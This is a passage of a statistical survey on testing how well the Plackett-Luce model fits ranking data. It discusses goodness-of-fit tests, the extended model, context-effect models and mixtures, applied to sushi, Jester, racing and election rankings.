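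The method still rejected the plain model on a marketing survey in which 435 customers ranked six features of a car, such as price, brand and exterior design. With a single set of worths, the p-value for first places was below 0.0001. With two groups of customers, the p-values were 0.079 for first places and 0.505 for pairwise counts. About 71% of customers fell into a group that cared mostly about looks, and the rest into one that put price first. The single set of worths had scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which is widely used to choose the number of groups. Such criteria only compare the candidate models, so the best one may still fit badly.

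Mollica and Tardella also checked for a simpler sign of misfit. Under the model, items of greater worth are more likely to be ranked in the top $k$, for every $k$. If the share of rankings that place each item in the top $k$ is plotted against $k$, the curves for different items should therefore never cross, apart from sampling error. The curves for several of the car features crossed.

Checking subgroups separately can reveal poor fit that a check on everyone together misses. A ten-group mixture for the psychologists' election passed overall but clearly failed when Mollica and Tardella checked ballots of each length separately.

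### Filling the places in another order

A person may pick a favourite, then the item they like least, and sort out the middle afterwards. The extended Plackett-Luce model allows for this with an additional parameter, the reference order $\rho$, which lists the places in the order in which people fill them. If $r(j)$ is the item in place $j$ of a ranking of $m$ items, its probability is

$$P(r) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{\alpha_{r(\rho_t)}}{\alpha_{r(\rho_t)} + \alpha_{r(\rho_{t+1})} + \dots + \alpha_{r(\rho_m)}}.$$

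With four items, $\rho = (4, 1, 3, 2)$ means that people fill last place first, then first place, then third and second. The order $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ gives the ordinary model, and $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ gives the version in which people remove the worst remaining item at each step. An item with a large worth tends to be picked early, so a large worth indicates a high rank only if people fill the top places early.

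Mollica and Tardella devised two tests for this model. One uses a property they were the first to prove: the more often people pick an item first, the less often they leave it until last. If the analyst ranks $m$ items by how often people pick them first, and again by how often people leave them until last, each item's two ranks should add up to $m + 1$. The test statistic is the total deviation from $m + 1$, minimised over all pairs of places that could be filled first and last.

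The other test checks Luce's choice axiom. At each step, for every pair of items still available, it compares how many people go on to pick one before the other with how many the worths predict. The statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected count. As published, the sum includes only one direction of each pair, so its value depends on how the items are numbered. For the altered electorate of 60 and the ordinary order of picks, it is 9.0 with the items numbered A, B, C and 17.7 with the numbering reversed. Simulation with the same numbering keeps the false alarm rate correct, but the arbitrary choice of numbering can still change the p-value.

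Mollica and Tardella compared both tests with the summary checks on simulated data, using 100 samples for each setting and 1,000 simulated data sets for each p-value. The table gives the share of 300-ranking samples in which each test rejected the extended model at the 5% level. The Mallows rankings use Kendall distance, and the normal noise has a different variance for each item.

| Statistic | Extended model true, 10 items | Mallows, 5 items | Mallows, 10 items | Normal noise, 5 items | Normal noise, 10 items |
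|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0% | 60% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Choice axiom, step by step | 0% | 52% | 82% | 76% | 94% |
| Pairwise counts | 2% | 19% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| First places | 1% | 21% | 35% | 63% | 83% |
| First and last steps | 1% | 1% | 4% | 8% | 46% |

The check on positions did best, and the axiom test came close. The test based on first and last steps was nearly useless against the Mallows model, which also has the property this test checks. The false alarm rates were mostly well below the intended 5%, so the tests are conservative and could probably detect more than they did.

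With 40 items, however, the check on positions rejected the true model in 47% of samples of 300 rankings and 83% of samples of 600. The likely cause is the search for the reference order. Forty places have about $10^{48}$ possible orders, and if the search settles on a wrong one, the fitted model is a poor fit, which the test is more likely to detect in a larger sample. An analyst who tests only the ordinary order of picks avoids this problem.

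The results on real data were mixed. None of the five tests rejected the model for 32 people's rankings of four salad dressings by tartness, with p-values of 0.63 or more, but 32 rankings are too few for this to be strong evidence that the model fits. In the other data set, 143 graduates of the Technion in Israel ranked ten occupations by prestige.

| Statistic | p-value, all 143 | Larger group | Smaller group |
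|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.138 |
| Choice axiom, step by step | 0.025 | 0.416 | 0.603 |
| Pairwise counts | below 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.187 |
| First places | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.509 |
| First and last steps | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.288 |

Four of the five tests rejected the extended model, and therefore the ordinary one as well. Mollica and Tardella then fitted a mixture of two groups. In the larger group, with 72% of the graduates, the reference order ran almost exactly from the bottom place to the top. In the smaller group, it ran almost exactly from top to bottom. The p-values within the groups were higher, but some of that increase comes from the small size of the groups, which have only about 100 and 40 members, and from the fitting procedure, which formed each group to suit the model.

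Passing these tests would not have vindicated the ordinary model either, because the extended model includes many others. In *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020) calculated the probability of each order of places (the reference order) given the rankings. They used the 83 surviving rankings from an old experiment in which students ranked five words by how strongly they associated them with "song". The order $(3, 2, 1, 4, 5)$ had a probability of 99.2%, and the ordinary order had a probability of essentially zero. The ordinary model also predicted some results badly. Its prediction for the share of students who put "score" in third place was off by 34 percentage points.

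It seems unlikely that students began by choosing a word for third place. Johnson and colleagues prefer to treat the extended model as a flexible distribution over rankings, which seems safer. The result is good evidence that the ordinary model fits these rankings badly, but only weak evidence of how the students decided on them.

### Testing the axiom on choices and pairs

Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published the best-known test of Luce's choice axiom in economics in 1984. It uses single choices. The analyst estimates the utilities from everyone's choices, then removes an option along with the people who chose it and re-estimates the remaining utilities. If the axiom holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. When the test compares estimates of only one utility difference, the statistic is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the difference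 between their variances, and its null distribution is chi-square with one degree of freedom.

If first choices are the only data, the test cannot detect a poor fit. Among the 600 voters, 200 put B first and 100 put C first, and removing the 300 who put A first doesn't change those numbers. Economists rely on variables such as price, whose effect should be the same in both estimates. Rankings allow a more direct test, because the people who put A first also reveal whether they prefer B or C. Removing A from every ballot leaves B ahead of C by 500 to 100, so the odds of B over C rise from 2 to 5. The same calculation gives a statistic of about 280, a clear rejection.

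The test result depends on which option the analyst removes. Removing C changes the odds between A and B only from 1.5 to 1.4, and the statistic is 3.2, below the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The statistic's denominator is a difference between two estimates, so it can be near zero or even negative in a real sample.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that any general test for violations of the axiom needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives to keep its worst-case error low. The result holds for finite samples, not only in the limit. So many samples are needed because the number of possible choice sets also grows exponentially. Ten items form 1,013 sets of two or more, and a violation could be spread thinly over any of them.

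Their samples are choices from sets, so the result does not give the number of complete rankings an analyst needs. It also concerns the violations that are hardest to detect. Tests aimed at particular violations can work with far less data, as the simulations with 300 rankings show.

For pairwise comparisons the outlook is much better. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study the pairwise version of the model. They estimate the worths from the same balance equations as the method of moments. If $s_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$, the model implies

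$$(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)\,s_{ij} = \alpha_i$$

for every pair, apart from sampling error. Their statistic adds up the squared differences between the two sides, with a correction so that chance variation in the shares doesn't inflate the total.

A test can reliably detect a violation of the model only if the true pairwise probabilities are far enough from those implied by the nearest set of worths. Distance here is roughly the typical error in a pairwise probability. "Reliably" means that the worst-case false alarm rate and the worst-case rate of missed violations add up to at most one half. With $n$ items and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, and no test can improve on that rate. Adding items therefore makes violations easier to detect if the number of comparisons per pair stays the same.

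The theorem doesn't apply directly to full rankings, because it assumes that all comparisons are independent, and the 45 pairs from one person's sushi ranking are not. An analyst could satisfy that assumption by taking one random pair from each ballot. The 5,000 sushi rankings would then yield about 111 comparisons per pair, and $1/\sqrt{nk}$ would be 0.03, or three percentage points. The actual limit is an unknown multiple of that, and Makur and Singh instead use a permutation method to set the cut-off for real data. Passing the test also wouldn't establish that the model holds for whole rankings, since choosing the best item first and eliminating the worst item first can give identical pairwise probabilities.

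### Kernel tests

A newer family of tests compares whole distributions without counting every ranking. A kernel measures how similar two rankings are, for example with a value that shrinks as the Kendall distance between them grows. A kernel Stein test combines a kernel with functions built from the model so that their average is zero when the model is true. These functions use only ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring rankings, so any constant that scales all the probabilities cancels out. The test statistic sums a term for every pair of observations. To get a null distribution, the analyst gives each observation a random plus or minus sign and recalculates the sum, repeating this many times.

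*Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) extends the method to models in which the distribution of rankings depends on a background variable. The paper tests it on simulated rankings of six items from a Mallows model whose concentration varied with that variable. The test kept to its intended false alarm rate. When the tested model had the wrong concentration throughout, it did about as well as a standard method that compares the data with a sample simulated from the model. When only a fifth of the tested model was wrong, the standard method rarely detected the error, and the kernel Stein test detected it more often.

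None of those rankings came from people or from the Plackett-Luce model. The test's main advantage, avoiding the scaling constant, helps little here because the Plackett-Luce formula already gives exact probabilities. It would help more with Mallows models based on squared differences, whose constant is hard to compute. The test also requires a model fully specified in advance, so an analyst who estimates the worths from the same ballots has to account for that estimation, for instance by fitting the model on half the ballots and testing it on the other half.

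### The size of the misfit

No simple model describes people exactly, and a large enough sample will reveal any error that a test can detect. Suppose that 95% of an electorate ranks three items in the proportions of the original 60 voters, who follow the model, and 5% in the proportions of the altered electorate. The worths are still 3, 2 and 1, and the model puts only 1.25% of ballots in the wrong place, however many people vote. With 600 ballots, this misfit adds about 0.5 to a statistic that averages 3 when the model holds, so the test would almost always miss it. With 50,000 ballots, it adds about 43, enough for a p-value of roughly two in a billion.

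A p-value therefore mixes the size of the misfit with the size of the sample. The share of ballots that would have to change for the counts to match the model is a simple measure of misfit alone:

$$D = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_r |O_r - E_r|,$$

where $N$ is the number of ballots.

| Electorate | Ballots | $X^2$ | Misplaced ballots, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered electorate | 60 | 20.8 | 25% |
| C first or last | 600 | 178 | 15% |
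| 5% altered | 50,000 | 43 | 1.25% |

The altered electorate has the smallest $X^2$ but the worst fit. The measure of fit is also flawed, because chance variation alone makes it positive. With ten items and nearly every ballot unique, it is close to 100% even when the model is true. For long lists, the errors in first-place or pairwise shares, with their confidence intervals, are more useful.

A test can detect a misfit that is too small to affect the group ranking. Makur and Singh prove that, with $n$ items, a deviation of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the pairwise model can be enough to make the ranking by worth disagree with the Borda count. With $k$ comparisons per pair, their test can detect deviations smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$. When there are hundreds of comparisons per pair, a rejection by itself is therefore no reason to distrust the ranking.

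How much misfit is tolerable depends on how the model is used, as a racing example from Johnson and colleagues illustrates. They fitted the ordinary and extended models to the finishing orders of 20 drivers in 21 Formula 1 races, then compared the drivers' results with each model's predictions.

| Driver and result | Observed | Ordinary model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, wins | 11 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
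| Hamilton, top three | 17 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Hamilton, top ten | 20 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Ricciardo, wins | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ricciardo, top three | 2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Ricciardo, top ten | 13 | 10.9 | 16.8 |

The ordinary model predicts fewer than half of Lewis Hamilton's actual wins, probably because of the one race in which he finished outside the top ten. In a best-first model, a driver finishes outside the top ten only if he is passed over at ten or more successive picks. This is so unlikely for a driver with a very high worth that a single bad race lowers the estimate of his worth. The extended model largely corrects the underprediction of Hamilton's wins but does worse on Daniel Ricciardo's top-three and top-ten finishes. The ordinary model is accurate enough for predicting whether Hamilton will finish in the top ten, but it would badly mislead someone betting on him to win.

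## Predicting rankings the model has not seen

A test of fit can reject the Plackett-Luce model without identifying a better one. To look for one, researchers fit several models to some of the rankings and compare how well they predict the rest. Most of these comparisons use the 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and another model usually predicts better than Plackett-Luce when the models are fitted to more than a few dozen rankings.

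It is harder to establish why the Plackett-Luce model predicts worse than a richer model. Diners may differ from one another in ways that a single set of worths can't describe. Or the odds that a diner picks one item over another may depend on what else is left, which is inconsistent with Luce's choice axiom. Either would give a richer model a better score.

### A separate variance for each item

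In the noisy-utility account, the Plackett-Luce model adds noise with the same variance to every item's utility. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise and gives each item its own variance. For ten kinds of sushi, this normal random utility model has a mean and a variance for each kind, but only 18 of these 20 parameters are free, because the zero point and the scale of utility are arbitrary. The Plackett-Luce model has nine free parameters.

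The extra freedom makes fitting much slower, because no simple formula gives the probability of a ranking. The fitting method starts with a guess at the means and variances and draws utilities for each voter that agree with the voter's ranking. It does this by repeatedly picking one item on a ballot and redrawing its utility from a normal distribution, cut off so that the item stays between its two neighbours. It then updates the means and variances to match the drawn utilities, and repeats the process. This took about 13 seconds per voter for an election with 15 candidates. At that rate, 5,000 voters would take more than 18 hours, whereas Turner and colleagues fitted the Plackett-Luce model to the sushi data in 1.4 seconds.

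The researchers fitted both models to small random samples of sushi rankings and scored them on 100 other rankings. The table gives the normal model's advantage in log-likelihood per ranking, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Rankings used for fitting | Advantage on those rankings | Advantage on 100 other rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 (0.42) | −0.56 (0.90) |
| 50 | 0.45 (0.13) | 0.40 (0.05) |

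When fitted to ten rankings, the normal model fitted its own sample better but predicted other people's rankings worse on average, though the results varied too much to show which model predicted better. With 50 rankings, it kept nearly all of its advantage when predicting new people's rankings.

*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* also reports the Akaike information criterion, which should add a penalty of two points for each extra parameter. The published figures match a penalty of only one point for each of the normal model's ten extra parameters. With the full penalty, the criterion still favours the normal model at 50 rankings, but at ten rankings it slightly favours Plackett-Luce, as the held-out scores do.

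Mao and colleagues fitted the normal model to all 5,000 rankings and compared predicted and observed shares for every pair of items. The normal model came close on nearly all the shares, while the Plackett-Luce and Mallows models visibly missed many of them. The comparison used the same rankings as the fit, but 20 parameters can't overfit 5,000 rankings by much. Sea urchin had the highest variance and tuna roll the lowest. Fatty tuna came first and cucumber roll last, so the rankings were the right way round despite the confusion over the direction of the original data.

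The Plackett-Luce model can't describe an item that many people love and many others hate. Under the model, if at least a tenth of people put one of ten items first, at most a tenth can put it last. In the race account, an item comes last when all nine rivals finish before it. For a given total worth of the rivals, this is most likely when they are equally strong, because $\log(1 - e^{-\alpha t})$, the logarithm of a rival's chance of finishing by time $t$, is a concave function of its worth $\alpha$. If the item has at least a tenth of the total worth, nine equal rivals are each no stronger than it is, so it comes last no more often than any of them, and therefore at most a tenth of the time. The normal model has no such limit. If nine items have standard normal utilities and the tenth has the same mean but twice the standard deviation, the tenth comes first on nearly a quarter of ballots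 and last equally often.

### Scores that depend on what is left

Seshadri and colleagues changed a different part of the model. Their contextual repeated selection model still builds a ranking from successive picks, but every available item can raise or lower the appeal of every other. The probability of picking $x$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq x} v_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq y} v_{yz}\right)},$$

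where $v_{xz}$ is the amount that the presence of $z$ adds to the score of $x$. The Plackett-Luce model is the special case in which each item lowers all its rivals' scores by its own utility, so that $v_{xz} = -u_z$. The score of $x$ is then $u_x$ minus the total utility of everything in the set. That total is the same for every item, so it cancels and leaves Luce's formula.

The extra parameters let the model fit the electorate with 50 ABC voters and 50 CBA voters much better than Plackett-Luce can. Suppose A and C each add 9 to the other's score and 3 to B's, while B adds nothing to theirs. With all three items available, A and C score 9 and B scores 6, so B has only a 2% chance of being picked first. If A is picked first, B then scores 3 and C scores 0, so B is picked next about 95% of the time. The model gives 93% of its probability to the two rankings that voters submitted, compared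 with 34% for the best Plackett-Luce fit.

Ten items have 90 such adjustments, of which 89 are free. To reduce the number of parameters, Seshadri and colleagues give each item two vectors of length $r$, one for its effect on other items and one for its susceptibility to them. Each adjustment is the dot product of one item's effect vector and the other's susceptibility vector. Ten items have 20 coordinates when $r = 1$ and 160 when $r = 8$. Because 160 is more than the number of adjustments, the model with $r = 8$ is in effect the full model for the sushi data.

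The table gives held-out log losses from five-fold cross-validation, so lower is better.

| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Contextual, $r=1$ | Contextual, $r=4$ | Contextual, $r=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.94 | 13.57 | 13.47 |
| Ten small datasets of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 5.54 |
| Those ten and 41 others with partial rankings | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 112.1 | 103.9 | 102.6 |
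| Search-engine results | 12.2 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 9.8 |

The contextual model also did better on ballots from three Irish constituencies.

Uniform guessing scores ln(10!) = 15.10 on the sushi data. Plackett-Luce improves on that by 0.86 and the contextual model by 1.63, nearly twice as much. This means that Plackett-Luce typically gives a new person's ranking 2.4 times the probability that uniform guessing does, and the contextual model 5.1 times. The standard errors are 0.02, so chance can't explain the gap.

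The exception is the ten small datasets of complete rankings, where Plackett-Luce scored 5.52 and no version of the contextual model beat it. The standard errors run from 0.07 to 0.15, so this is a tie, but it is still a reason not to generalise from the sushi survey. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviews 163 papers from three artificial intelligence conferences. The sushi survey was the most popular real dataset in those papers, so much of what researchers believe about human rankings comes from one survey about ten dishes.

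Seshadri and colleagues also reported a loss of 22.23 for the Mallows model on the sushi data. This is worse than uniform guessing, so the fit is very unlikely to be sound. They used a greedy approximation to find the central ranking, then searched numerically for the concentration parameter $\phi$. If that ranking was good, a loss of 22.23 corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.285. At that value, the average person would disagree with the central ranking on about three of the 45 pairs, whereas real respondents disagree on more than 15.

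With the concentration set properly, Mallows comes within about 0.03 of Plackett-Luce on these data, and it has done better in other comparisons. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) cites an earlier comparison on rankings of potatoes that favoured Mallows, and its own comparison of mixtures of the two models also favoured Mallows.

### Several kinds of diner

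A mixture model keeps Luce's axiom but drops the assumption that everyone shares one set of worths. If a share $\pi_g$ of the population belongs to group $g$, with worths $\alpha^{(g)}$, the probability of a ranking is

$$P(r) = \sum_g \pi_g \, P_{\text{PL}}\!\left(r \mid \alpha^{(g)}\right).$$

Because nobody knows who belongs to which group, the usual fitting method alternates between estimating each person's probability of belonging to each group and refitting each group's worths with those probabilities as weights. It can stop at a solution that small changes don't improve but that isn't the best one. This can't happen when the Plackett-Luce model has a single group. Nguyen and Zhang recommend mixtures for varied populations and work on this fitting problem in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023).

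Min and Gomes, who found that a single Plackett-Luce model failed on their artificial two-camp data, also tested their methods on sushi rankings. They trained neural networks to generate rankings from respondents' personal attributes, then compared these with the rankings of 1,000 people left out of training. One network predicted a single set of worths for each respondent, and another predicted a mixture of four. A third method, PermFlow, doesn't use worths. It starts with a table of random numbers and moves it in small steps towards a table that encodes a ranking.

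The figures for first choices and top threes are the share of people whose rankings would have to change for the generated and real distributions to match. The last column compares the real training and held-out rankings in the same way, and these differ only by chance.

| Error in | Plackett-Luce | Mixture of four | PermFlow, two versions | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 16.9% | 7.0% | 5.1% and 6.0% | 3.5% |
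| Top three | 47.9% | 38.2% | 39.0% and 43.4% | 29.5% |
| Pairwise shares | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | 1.9 and 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

The Plackett-Luce model misplaces about one first choice in six, even though its worths can vary with a respondent's attributes. The mixture removes about three quarters of the avoidable error in first choices, about two thirds in pairwise shares and about half in top threes. Each group in the mixture obeys Luce's axiom, yet the mixture performs about as well as a far more flexible method.

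None of the models predicts an individual's ranking well. The average correlation between a generated ranking and the respondent's own is 0.149 for Plackett-Luce, 0.155 for the mixture and 0.148 for the main version of PermFlow. Min and Gomes don't use this figure to choose between models, because a model can raise its score by producing the same safe ranking every time. Still, the figures show that a model can describe respondents as a group much better without predicting each person's ranking much better.

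*Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data* (2026) also identified four types of preference in the sushi data, using a model-selection criterion to choose the number. Its model can place a person between types instead of wholly in one. Shrimp and sea urchin characterise one of the types, which fits Mao and colleagues' finding that people disagree most about sea urchin.

*On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) reports the one contrary result, that adding groups improved the Plackett-Luce model's fit to sushi choices only slightly. However, it scored predictions of the favourite item in pairs and larger sets, not of whole rankings, and that score leaves little room for improvement. If the true share for a pair is 60% and a model predicts 56%, the error adds only about 0.003 to the log loss.

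### Context or different people

Seshadri and colleagues built their model to represent context effects, but its success on the sushi data is not evidence that diners' preferences depend on context. In the electorate of 50 ABC and 50 CBA voters, no voter's preference between two candidates depends on who else is available. B does better once A is removed because the voters who picked A first are exactly those who prefer B to C. The contextual model describes this pattern very well by treating a difference between voters as an effect of A's absence.

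The mistake would matter to a restaurant serving these 100 voters if it ran out of A before anyone ordered. Half of them would choose B and half would choose C, but the contextual model fitted to their rankings predicts that 95% would choose B. It also implies that putting A back on the menu raises C's share from 5% to 49%. In a random utility model, adding an option cannot raise a rival's share, and Ragain and Ugander note that the contextual choice model is not a random utility model. Yet the voters' preferences are fixed, so a random utility model with correlated utilities describes them perfectly.

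The same problem affects any survey in which everyone ranks the same list. Items leave a respondent's remaining options only when that respondent picks them, so the remaining set always carries information about the person. Researchers can isolate the effect of context only if someone other than the respondent chooses which items are available, as in an experiment.

The other sushi results suggest that differences between people account for much of the gain. In the normal model, each person draws one set of utilities and sorts it, so there are no context effects within an individual. Its advantage of 0.40 per ranking is about half of the contextual model's 0.77, with nine extra free parameters instead of 80. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from samples of 50 rankings and the other from samples of 4,000. The four-group mixture also has no context effects within its groups,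 and it removed most of the avoidable error in first choices and pairwise shares.

These studies didn't score a mixture and the contextual model on the same held-out rankings, so some of the 0.77 could come from context. That comparison would be easy to run. An analyst could also check whether the order of a person's first two picks helps predict the third, which a mixture generally allows but the contextual model does not.

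### Half of a person's jokes

The Jester data allow a cleaner test of differences between people, because each user rated many jokes. In *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) used the 7,200 users in one release who had rated all 100 jokes. They turned each user's ratings into a ranking, breaking ties at random. They then fitted several models to a random selection of each user's jokes and predicted how that user ranked the rest.

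One model gave every user a separate utility for every joke, which makes 712,800 free parameters. Another had the same parameters but added a penalty that favours utilities built from a few shared dimensions of taste. If one dimension were crudeness, each user would have a score for how much they like crude jokes, and each joke would have a score for how crude it is. The Plackett-Luce model gave all 7,200 users the same utilities and had only 99 free parameters.

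When the researchers used only a small share of each user's jokes, the Plackett-Luce model predicted best. As the share grew, the penalised personal model became the better predictor and remained so over most of the range. A version of the personal model fitted to pairwise comparisons did about equally well. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured the footrule distance between predicted and actual rankings instead of the likelihood. The personal model without the penalty had the worst likelihood.

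A "small sample" here has fewer jokes per user but the same number of users. With a tenth of the jokes, the 7,200 users still supply 72,000 ranked places, which is plenty for estimating 99 worths, but each user has ranked only ten jokes, which is very little for learning an individual's sense of humour.

The Plackett-Luce model is eventually outperformed, which directly contradicts its assumptions. If everyone shared one set of utilities and the noise was independent, knowing how someone ranked half the jokes would not help predict how they ranked the other half. It does help, and the context effects described by the contextual model can't be the reason, because users rated the jokes separately rather than picking from a shrinking set. The gain must come mainly from lasting differences in taste.

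The experiment doesn't measure how well any of the models would predict a new user's ranking, since every user in the test had also contributed data to the fit. More recent work on Jester doesn't measure this either. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses choices among three jokes at a time to calculate confidence intervals for the ranks of ten jokes, but it assumes the Plackett-Luce model rather than testing it.

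### How many rankings a richer model needs

The sushi and Jester results both show a simple model winning on scarce data and losing later. A standard large-sample approximation makes this more precise. Each free parameter that an analyst estimates from $n$ rankings adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected held-out log loss. If a richer model has $k$ more free parameters than Plackett-Luce, and would be better by $g$ per ranking with unlimited data, it should pull ahead when

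$$n > \frac{k}{2g}.$$

For the normal model on sushi, $k$ is 9 and $g$ is roughly 0.4, so the break-even point is about 11 rankings. That agrees with the experiment, which found no clear winner at 10 rankings and a clear one at 50. For the full contextual model, $k$ is 80 and $g$ is about 0.77, so the break-even point is about 52 rankings. The approximation is crude for samples this small, and flexible models often do worse than it predicts. But with 4,000 rankings, the contextual model's extra parameters reduce its gain of about 0.77 per ranking by only about 0.01.

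The ten small datasets on which Plackett-Luce did about as well as the full contextual model average 512 rankings each, with about 410 used for fitting. With six items, the contextual model has 24 more free parameters than Plackett-Luce, and estimating them worsens its predictions by about 0.03 per ranking. The largest margin by which it trails Plackett-Luce in the results is also 0.03. The tie is therefore what one would expect if those rankings had almost no extra structure, but the results would look much the same if estimation error had cancelled out a small real gain.

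Seshadri and colleagues prove that, for $m$ items and $n$ rankings, the expected squared error of the estimated Plackett-Luce utilities is at most a constant times $m/n$. For the full contextual model, they could prove only a bound proportional to $m^7/n$, which is useless in practice because $m^7$ is ten million for ten items. Their simulations suggest that the error actually scales more like $m^2/n$, or $mr/n$ for the version with vectors of length $r$.

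A richer model can also avoid most of the loss in predictive accuracy if its parameters are constrained. Negahban and colleagues took 807 complete rankings of five candidates from an Irish opinion poll and divided the respondents into 60 groups by sex, marital status, class and location. A model with separate utilities for each group predicted much worse than a single Plackett-Luce model. With the penalty that favours a few shared dimensions, the 60-group model predicted only as well as the single model.

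## What election ballots show

Voters often belong to parties or factions known in advance, so elections are a good way to test whether the Plackett-Luce model fails because people differ from one another or because their choices violate Luce's axiom. Ballots also pose problems that sushi surveys don't, because voters may copy a party's list, rank a strong rival to their favorite last for tactical reasons, or rank only one candidate.

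### Two camps of psychologists

The counts of first and last places in the American Psychological Association's 1980 election show that one set of worths can't describe the voters. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the candidate with the most first places must have the fewest last places. In Mollica and Tardella's figures for the 5,738 complete ballots, candidate C had the most first places (28.0%) but also had 23.1% of the last places, almost as many as D, who had the most (23.4%). Candidate B had the fewest first places (13.5%) and so should have come last most often, but C, D and E all came last more often. Each share has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

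A candidate whom many voters put first and many others put last suggests rival camps. This election had two research psychologists (A and C), two clinicians (D and E) and a community psychologist (B). Diaconis (1989), in *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data*, analysed the complete ballots with a method that needs no information about who belongs to which camp. Ordinary spectral analysis splits a sound into frequencies. This version splits the 120 counts, one for each possible ranking, into parts of increasing complexity:

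- The constant part is the average count, 5,738/120, or about 48 ballots per ranking.
- The single-candidate part describes how often each candidate took each place. It has 16 free numbers.
- The pair part describes how often two given candidates took two given places, in either order, after removing everything that the simpler parts explain. It has 25 free numbers.
- Finer patterns account for the remaining 78 free numbers.

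The parts are orthogonal, so their mean squares add up to the mean square of the counts. *Representations and the symmetric group* (2024), a set of course notes that works through the example, gives a mean square of 459 for the pair part. The square root of 459 is about 21, so pair effects typically move a ranking's count by about 21 ballots from an average of 48. If everyone had ranked at random, pair effects would move it by about 3.

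Random ranking would put any given pair in the top two places on about 574 ballots. A and C shared those places on 376 more ballots than this average and their individual placings can explain, and D and E did so on 296 more. Wolff, in *What I Think About When I Think About Voting*, adds that voters also tended to put A and C together at the bottom, and quotes Diaconis's conclusion that they seem to "choose one type or the other, and then choose within". (The course notes call A and C the clinicians, the reverse of the description in the Rankcluster package. The pair effects are the same whichever is right.)

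The effects are large compared with what the Plackett-Luce model captures here. When counts stay fairly close to their average, a pattern in them can lower the log loss per ballot by about its mean square divided by twice the square of the average count. For the pair part, that is 459/(2 × 47.8²), or about 0.10. Mollica and Tardella's reported fit statistics imply that a Plackett-Luce model with a single set of worths lowers the log loss per ballot by only 0.012 compared with uniform guessing.

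They also fitted mixtures of several groups. The table gives the log losses that their statistics imply for the complete ballots, and the p-values from their posterior predictive checks.

| Groups | Free parameters | Log loss | p-value, first places | p-value, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0 | 4.787 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 4.776 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.677 | below 0.001 | 0.639 |
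| 3 | 14 | 4.666 | 0.043 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 19 | 4.657 | 0.179 | 0.478 |
| 7 | 34 | 4.648 | 0.503 | 0.512 |

Adding a second group lowers the log loss by 0.098, which is eight times the reduction from a single set of worths and close to the rough value of the pair effects. Further groups lower it much less. The models were scored on the same ballots used to fit them, but they have so few parameters that this lowers even the largest model's log loss by only a few thousandths.

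The check on pairs is weaker than its p-values suggest. It computes expected counts from worths averaged over the groups, but in a mixture, the share of ballots ranking one candidate above another is the average of the groups' own shares, which is generally a different number. Real and simulated ballots are compared with the same wrong expected counts, so the check shouldn't produce many false positives, but it may miss errors in the pairs.

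Analysts disagree about how many groups there are. Mollica and Tardella chose seven for the complete ballots. They note that Diaconis and, in 1993, Stern each found three, and that ten groups scored best in Jacques and Biernacki's 2014 analysis, with four scoring almost as well. Some of the seven groups, especially those that favour C, resemble Stern's. The number is hard to recover even when the model is true. In simulations with four Plackett-Luce groups and 1,000 ballots, the Bayesian information criterion correctly selected four groups in 66% of samples, and the best alternative did so in 81%.

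### Ballots that stop early

Of the 15,449 ballots, 5,141 named one candidate and 4,570 named two or three. Mollica and Tardella's figures show that the split of first places among the candidates varied with ballot length by more than chance would explain. The number of candidates a voter ranked was therefore related to the voter's preferences.

| Candidates named | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
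| One | 17.4% | 17.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% | 19.9% |
| Two | 21.6% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Three | 20.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| All five | 18.4% | 13.5% | 28.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |

C's share falls from 31.9% on ballots with two names to 20.1% on those with three, far more than chance could produce. A and C together took 53.5% of the first places on two-name ballots and 46.4% on complete ones, as one would expect if some of their supporters named only those two. The complete ballots are therefore not a representative sample of the electorate, although C leads both on them and on all ballots combined.

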